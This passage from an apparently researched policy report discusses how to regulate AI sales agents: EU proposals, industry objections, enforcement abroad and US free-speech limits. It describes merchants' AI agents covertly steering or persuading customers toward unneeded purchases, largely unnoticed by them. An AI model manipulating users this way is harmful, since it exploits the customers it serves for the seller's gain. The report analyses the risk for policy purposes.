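The European Law Institute, a non-profit body that proposes legal reforms, focuses on assistants that act for the buyer. It considered requiring them to serve only the consumer, but thought full disclosure of conflicts of interest more workable. It would also extend the law against manipulating consumers to cover attempts to manipulate their assistants. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, Busch's July 2026 paper for the think tank CERRE, warns that a merchant's agent has a built-in reason to steer people to the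 merchant's own products, and that they may not be able to see it. CERRE wants lighter rules for agents that need the consumer's confirmation at each step than for those that act alone. That distinction suits the risk of unauthorised purchases but helps less against persuasion, because a customer who has been persuaded will confirm the purchase.

### The case that existing law is enough

Technology companies argue that Europe should enforce the rules it has. *Digital fairness* (2025), by the industry trade association DIGITALEUROPE, points out that EU consumer law rests on broad principles so that it can adapt without constant revision. According to Goutbeek's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* (2025), Apple, Google and TikTok made similar arguments to the Commission. The Commission's review partly supports them. It found the existing laws still relevant and their general principles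 useful, but it also found gaps and legal uncertainty.

Peters (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*, a press release from the industry association CCIA Europe, raises two specific objections. The first is that AI agents would come under several authorities at once, including those for data protection, consumer protection and product safety. The second is that the proposal's wider definition of a vulnerable consumer, which includes someone whose judgement is impaired by misfortune, could push companies to monitor customers for signs of distress. The second objection is serious for a chatbot, because customers often mention their troubles without being asked. A rule against using this information to sell would avoid such monitoring better than a duty to look for it.

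Regulators outside the EU have mostly relied on existing law. A review by Australia's Treasury concluded in 2025 that the general rules in the national consumer law were broadly suited to AI. The Trivago case supports that view, though the regulator spent years in court and needed expert evidence about the algorithm. In the UK, the CMA has issued guidance on how current rules apply to AI agents, and it can fine a business without going to court.

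The FTC can demand internal records from an AI company without a new statute, as long as the company has kept them. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies that run AI chatbots, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor their products and how they make money from users' engagement. That inquiry centred on the safety of children and teenagers, not on selling.

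Dickinson argues that new rules have drawbacks people usually overlook. He cites research which found that under the EU's data protection law, companies collected less data, but consumers had more trouble finding products, developers made fewer new apps, and markets became more concentrated. A duty to run experiments could similarly burden a small shop far more than Amazon. Lawmakers could limit the duty to traders above a certain size, or let vendors test an agent once for many small clients.

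His main argument, that reputation and the threat of lawsuits deter most bad conduct, is weaker when the steering is hidden. A company's reputation suffers when customers notice the steering and tell others. Most readers in the book experiment did not notice it, and returns and complaints in the Javo trial stayed flat. A company will lose customers to competitors much sooner if its agent insults people than if the agent quietly sells them more broadband than they need.

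Shoppers might get more protection from AI agents of their own, which could compare every plan and would not be swayed by flattery. The European Law Institute proposes barring traders from blocking such agents without good reason. In August 2026, a US federal appeals court set aside a preliminary injunction that Amazon had won against a shopping agent from the AI company Perplexity, partly because the court regarded the user as the one accessing Amazon's systems. If buyers' agents became common, sellers would have fewer people to persuade. But the agents would help only customers who used them, and the woman who opened a chat about her frozen calls probably would not have used one, because she was not shopping.

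### The free-speech objection

In the United States, restricting truthful steering also raises a constitutional problem. The First Amendment protects truthful advertising for lawful products, though not misleading advertising. To restrict truthful advertising, the government must show that the restriction directly serves a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using doctors' prescription records to tailor sales pitches. The state worried that the pitches worked too well, but the Court held that "the fear that speech might persuade" was no reason to suppress it.

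The facts of that case are uncomfortably close to those of an AI sales agent that uses a customer's data to choose true and effective words. A company could claim the agent's words as its own speech under the same principle that made Air Canada liable. Courts have not settled whether a model's output is speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to decide, at an early stage of a case, that the output of Character.AI's chatbots was speech. But those chatbots were companions that spoke for nobody in particular, while a sales agent speaks for the trader.

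An American court might therefore strike down a law against "manipulative" conversation unless the law was limited mainly to deception. Requirements to disclose plain facts, such as a price or a conflict of interest, are more likely to survive because courts generally apply a more lenient test to them. Requirements to keep logs and measure results are safer still, because they leave the agent free to make any truthful pitch, and telemarketers have kept records of their scripts for decades.
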